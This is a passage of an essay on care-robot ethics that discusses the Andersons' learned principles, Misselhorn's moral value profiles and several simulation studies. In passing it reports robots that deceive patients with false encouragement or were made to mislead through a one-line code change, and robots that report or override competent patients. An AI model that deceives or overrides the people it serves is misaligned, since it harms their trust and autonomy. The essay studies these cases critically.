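The Andersons later programmed Nao, a small humanoid robot, with a learned principle. *Robot Be Good*, their *Scientific American* article, describes how the robot could find a patient, walk over with the medicine, talk to the patient and e-mail an overseer, typically a doctor. The overseer first told it when the medicine was due, how much harm could result from missing it, how much good it could do, and how long each effect would take. As time passed, the robot recalculated how far each action would fulfil or violate its duties. It reminded the patient once the principle favoured doing so, and notified the overseer only when the patient could come to harm or lose a considerable benefit.

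This is more sensible than a device that calls the doctor after three refusals whatever the medicine is, because the robot would act sooner if a patient refused insulin than if they refused a vitamin tablet. But the robot did all its moral learning during software design, so it learned nothing about the individual patient's values.

Later versions of the principle also gave less weight to refusals. According to Scientific American, the robot should challenge a competent patient whenever it would otherwise fail to prevent harm or would severely neglect the patient's welfare. The refusal no longer has to be less than fully autonomous. Anderson and Anderson's *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents* gives a later principle under which the robot should notify an overseer if doing so scores at least one point better on avoiding harm, whatever the autonomy scores. In their example,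 silence scores −1 on harm and notifying scores +1, so the robot notifies.

Such a robot would report the religious man to a doctor, even though MedEthEx accepts his refusal. That is milder than arguing with the man, and the doctor may already know. However, the man might see the report as a breach of confidence, and once harm is likely, the robot would report him whatever he said about his faith.

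Anderson and Anderson propose checking such principles with an "Ethical Turing Test", which compares the machine's choices with an ethicist's. Because the test measures only agreement, it can't reveal that the ethicist is wrong. To guard against this, they would keep machines out of areas where ethicists disagree.

### Misselhorn's objections

The most basic of Misselhorn's three objections to this approach concerns the experts. It is unclear what qualifies somebody as an expert in ethics, and careful, rational people weigh the same moral considerations differently. In care, the decision mostly affects the patient, so letting specialists make it is paternalistic. The Andersons' more recent work also draws on public opinion, but this only adds a majority to the people deciding for the patient.

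Misselhorn also thinks three duties are too few. They don't separate physical health from mental wellbeing, and they may not capture dignity or privacy. For example, a robot could score very well on harm and benefit even if it breached a man's privacy by reminding him about his bladder tablets in front of his neighbour.

Finally, the learned rule is the same for everyone. Two women who miss the same tablet get the same reminders, even if one is grateful for them and the other feels nagged.

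The last two objections seem right. The objection to experts is weaker in one respect, because asking patients about their values does not settle whether a particular refusal is autonomous. The man who denies his cancer might sincerely say that he values his health above everything, and somebody would still have to notice that he is wrong about the facts.

### From interviews to a moral value profile

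Misselhorn's alternative is a hybrid design for people who live at home, are physically frail and can still make fundamental decisions. It has five steps:

1. Researchers interview people who need care about the values that matter to them. They sort the answers with the help of Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen's capabilities approach, which asks what people must be able to do and be in order to flourish.
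2. They write scenarios from daily care in which these values conflict. One might ask how soon, and how obtrusively, a robot should check on someone who hasn't moved.
3. Engineers turn the scenarios into software that can infer a user's values from the answers.
4. In a training phase at home, the user chooses between options in each scenario. From these choices the robot builds a moral value profile, a model of how this user ranks values such as autonomy, health and privacy.
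5. The robot keeps adjusting the profile as the user rates its decisions, and the user can override it at any time.

The list of values is fixed, but their weights vary by user. A woman who cares a lot about autonomy and little about health risks would get fewer checks than a neighbour with the opposite priorities.

A simple ranking of values would not be enough, because someone who puts autonomy above health may still want an ambulance for a stroke. The robot also needs to be told how much risk outweighs how much intrusion, and the scenarios could supply this. Suppose a man wants the robot to call for help if there is a 10% chance that he needs it, but not if the chance is 5%. Under the earlier formula for weighing a missed call against an unwanted one, he considers a missed call between 9 and 19 times as bad as an unwanted one. Few people think in percentages, so the robot should ask whether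 he would accept nine needless calls to get one that he needed.

The robot can also misread the reasons for a choice. A woman who declines night-time monitoring may value her privacy, or she may not want her daughter to worry. These reasons lead to different answers about whether to send her blood pressure to the clinic, and a robot that records only her choice can't tell which reason she had.

Nobody had carried out Misselhorn's design when it was published in 2019, and Misselhorn's 2024 article still presents it as a proposal. Researchers have since tried related ideas in simulation. In *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) simulated a resident who acknowledges a medication reminder but does not take the medicine. The robot can report this to a care worker at once, record it for later review, or remind her again. A fixed rule requires it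 to report. It may break the rule only if similar cases in its memory support doing so and the action fits its "character", the settings for how much it values autonomy and wellbeing and how much risk it accepts.

One care practitioner with over ten years' experience judged all the cases in that memory, and ethicists reviewed the robot's behaviour. The settings let the same robot favour autonomy in one care home and wellbeing in another, but they describe the home rather than the resident. The software also scores recording a missed dose as good for the resident's autonomy, which assumes that she meant to miss it, when she may have dropped the tablet by accident.

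Reichert, Memon and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots*, do use individual profiles. Their robot is guiding Alice, who has a small child with her and urgently needs a bathroom, when Bob, who is elderly, asks for help finding the pharmacy. Each user has ranked from 1 to 5 how much priority different needs deserve. Alice gives 4 to having small children, 3 to urgency and 2 to old age, so by her ranking her request scores 7 and Bob's scores 2. Bob gives 5, 3 and 4 in the same order, so even by his ranking Alice's request scores higher, with 8 to his 4, and the robot stays with her.

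If neither person's request succeeds under the other's profile, the robot falls back on a rule such as first come, first served. This rewards people who set selfish profiles. Had Bob come first and ranked old age at 5 and everything else at 1, Alice's request would have lost by 5 to 2 under his profile. Bob's request would still have lost under hers, so he would have won because he came first. Reichert and colleagues rely partly on users to cooperate, and require outside proof of some emergencies. In simulation, the robot decided within 1.5 seconds. Neither of these simulations shows whether a frail person would recognise her own values in a profile after a month with the robot.

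### Learning rules from a teacher

A robot can also learn from one person who corrects it on the job. *Care Robots Learning Rules of Ethical Behavior* (Dyoub, Costantini and Letteri, 2022) describes Hal, an imaginary robot in a care home, and Robin, its human teacher. A resident called Carla asks Hal to fetch her some insulin from another resident, Dave. Hal hasn't met this situation before and asks Robin, who points out that Dave may be diabetic and need it himself.

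From six labelled examples, the program learns that taking insulin from a person is unethical unless the robot knows that the person is not diabetic. The form of this rule is sensible, because it treats the risky action as unethical when the robot lacks information. People can also read the rule, and the program needed far fewer examples to learn it than a neural network would. In another case, Hal learns not to take residents out of their rooms while they have COVID-19, and later refuses to help a resident with a positive test go down to the gym.

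But Hal learns only what Robin's examples contain. The insulin rule doesn't classify it as unethical to take insulin from anyone known not to be diabetic, even without asking, or to give it to Carla without checking whether she should have it. The COVID rule has no exception for a fire. Robin can add cases as problems come up, but some of these problems would come up only once. Dyoub and colleagues demonstrate the learning on these invented cases and say that the scarcity of examples is a main difficulty. They also want robots to learn individual patients' preferences and check that they are ethical before fulfilling them.

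*Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (2025) returns to the patient who refuses medicine and describes a related system by Dyoub and Lisi that uses fuzzy rules to estimate the risk of physical harm. A patient whose condition is 90% severe and whose mental capacity is 80% reduced gets a risk of 95%, or "very high". This single number doesn't show which of the two factors raised it. A nurse would want to know, because the severity of the illness affects how much harm a refusal will do, while reduced capacity also affects whether the robot should treat it as a real refusal.

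Other researchers use survey answers instead of a teacher. Chen, Arkin and colleagues, in *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*, asked 100 members of the public and 22 ethics experts whether a robot should give false encouragement to an older person who is practising sorting pills. The robot chooses between truth and deception at random, weighted by the answers, so if 60% of them favoured deception, it would deceive in about 60% of such situations. This preserves the disagreement among respondents, though perhaps none of them thought that honesty should depend on chance. The method also leaves out the patient's own view, although she has to rely on her pillbox afterwards.

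### The robot as a moral avatar

Misselhorn calls a robot with a good profile a "moral avatar", an extension of its user's moral character. It might respect her wishes better than relatives or carers, who can be tempted to impose their own views. It also wouldn't take decisions away from her, since it acts when she can't, for example when she has forgotten her medicine. The idea is attractive when the user is clear-headed and her choices mainly affect herself, but it has problems when she isn't clear-headed or her choices significantly affect other people.

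Some people ask for too little help. Suppose a widow believes she is a burden and tells the robot never to call a nurse at night. Her profile would look the same as a fiercely independent woman's, and an avatar that followed it faithfully would not call a nurse if either woman fell at night. Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for wishes shaped by poverty, oppression or other bad circumstances. Misselhorn would deal with them by discussing the values with users and ethicists in interviews and focus groups. That may improve the list of values, but the widow's low opinion of herself would affect the robot later, when she trains it alone at home.

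When an answer would greatly increase the widow's risk, a person should therefore ask her why. The ethicists' verdict on the man with the growth on his face is a reasonable model, because they recommended talking to him again rather than operating against his will. If the widow still wants no calls after talking to someone she trusts, the robot should probably respect that, unless she no longer responds.

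Dementia is a harder case, and Misselhorn excludes people with cognitive impairments from the design, which leaves out many of the people who might use a care robot. According to Bioethics Today's *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots*, mild cognitive impairment alone affects nearly 22% of Americans aged 65 and over. Someone may also train a robot at 78 and develop dementia at 82. If he then shouts at it every evening because he is confused, and the robot keeps adjusting to him, it would learn to stop reminding him about his heart tablets.

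Freezing his old profile would ignore that the reminders now frighten him. As with Mr A's camera, the robot should back off and a carer should review the arrangement, but the robot should not record his distress as a lasting change in his values.

A formula for autonomy can make the problem worse. Pontier, Widdershoven and colleagues, in *Moral Coppélia*, distinguish freedom from others, which includes privacy and physical integrity, from the ability to make a considered choice. Their software rates everything from 0 to 1 and calculates:

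autonomy = information × cognitive functioning × reflection × freedom from others

A person who scores 0.9 on each of the first three loses 0.73 units of autonomy if others take away all her freedom. A person with dementia who scores 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 loses only 0.03. By this measure, watching or restraining him takes away almost no autonomy, although he may be terrified. The software also counts harm, which could still rule out restraint, but his privacy would have little protection.

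Misselhorn says that a robot should disregard a user's wish to offend or injure others, so it can't completely copy the user's character. For example, it should refuse to send away every carer with a foreign accent, even if the user wants it to. Less obvious conflicts are more common. If a patient's profile ranks reassurance very highly, the robot might ring his daughter four times a night, although she has a claim to sleep. Misselhorn's design leaves out relatives and carers, on the ground that a competent patient should decide about his own care. That is a good reason to let him decide about his tablets, but it doesn't justify letting him decide how often the robot wakes his daughter.

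### Should patients be able to change the settings?

Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, argue against letting users adjust a robot's ethics settings. They showed that changing one line of code could make a robot that helped its partner in a game mislead it instead. If the settings are accessible, a user or a technician could move the robot outside an "ethical envelope", by accident or on purpose. Vanderelst and Winfield therefore propose hard-coding the ethics and giving neither access. They consider hacking an even greater danger, which hard-coding would not prevent. In Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018), Winfield writes that the risks now raise serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots at all.

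That argument mostly uses examples of driverless cars, whose settings affect strangers, whereas a reminder schedule mainly affects the person it reminds. Fixed settings reflect the manufacturer's preferences, so they aren't neutral either. A woman who can't make her robot check on her less often may switch it off, and then it won't detect a fall.

The idea of an envelope suggests a good compromise, in which engineers can hard-code the outer limits and let the patient choose within them. She might set the wait between reminders anywhere from ten minutes to a day, but no setting would let the robot hold her down. ElliQ, the talking lamp, already has such a limit. According to *Building a Companion* (2026), it cannot access or manage financial data even if the user asks. This protects a user if a fraudster has persuaded her to ask.

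Vanderelst and Winfield's worry still applies inside the envelope, especially when the robot learns its settings. A son could answer the training questions on his mother's behalf. A hurried carer who dismisses every reminder could teach the robot that the patient dislikes them. So before the robot changes anything that affects the patient's safety, it should tell her in plain words and wait for her agreement. It should also keep the old settings so that she or a nurse can restore them.

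### Should the robot's owner decide?

Many patients will use a robot that belongs to a hospital, an insurer or a relative. Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) describes a poll about this by the Open Roboethics Initiative, a think tank. In one case, Emma, a 68-year-old alcoholic who can no longer fetch things herself, orders her robot to bring her a drink against her doctor's advice. In the other, Jack, who is severely obese and has had a stroke, asks for junk food.

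Of the 325 respondents, more than three quarters said that a robot the patient owns should obey at least some of the time. Fewer than half said so if somebody else owned it. But when asked directly whether the decision should depend on ownership, respondents split evenly. Some were apparently influenced by ownership even though they didn't think it should matter, or hadn't thought about it until they were asked.

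A hospital that owns a robot can refuse to let it buy whisky for patients, as it can with its nurses, provided that Emma knows this before she accepts the robot. But owning the robot gives the hospital no authority over Emma's body or private information, so it couldn't use the robot to lock up a bottle she already has, or to report her drinking to her family without her consent.

Even a refusal to fetch is a serious matter in her case, because she can't get the drink any other way. If ownership decided the question, people who could afford a robot would keep their freedom and people who depend on a public one would lose it. One respondent suggested that the patient and the doctor go through the programming together, which is better than letting either the buyer or the robot settle it. (For an alcoholic, they would also have to discuss the dangers of stopping suddenly.)

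### What a profile leaves for national settings

Ramanayake and Nallur defend adjustable robots partly because ethical expectations vary between regions. But once a robot has a reliable profile of a patient, the average expectations in her country do not improve its estimate of what she wants.

National law still sets some of the limits. Reichert and colleagues have their robot follow users' preferences only as far as the law allows. A country can also have good reasons to limit choices that burden other people. If it has few ambulances, it might require a robot to check twice before calling one, even if the patient wants a call after every stumble.

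Before training, national averages could serve as a first guess, much as cultural knowledge did in the CARESSES trial, but the robot has to give them up quickly. Suppose the default wait between reminders is 20 minutes, and the robot gives this default the same weight as four answers from the patient. If she asks twice for an hour between reminders, averaging gives (4 × 20 + 2 × 60) / 6 ≈ 33 minutes, about half of what she requested. Averaging makes sense for guesses that the robot draws from her behaviour, but a clear request should replace the default at once.

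Local knowledge may matter most in choosing the training questions. If designers in Munich write all the scenarios, they may ask a woman in Shanghai how much she wants to know about an illness but never whether she would like her son to be told first. Her profile can't include that wish, however long she trains the robot. A manufacturer would need to repeat Misselhorn's first step, the interviews, in every country where it sells the robot. It would then need to ask users everywhere the resulting questions, since some patients in Munich may also want their sons to be told first.
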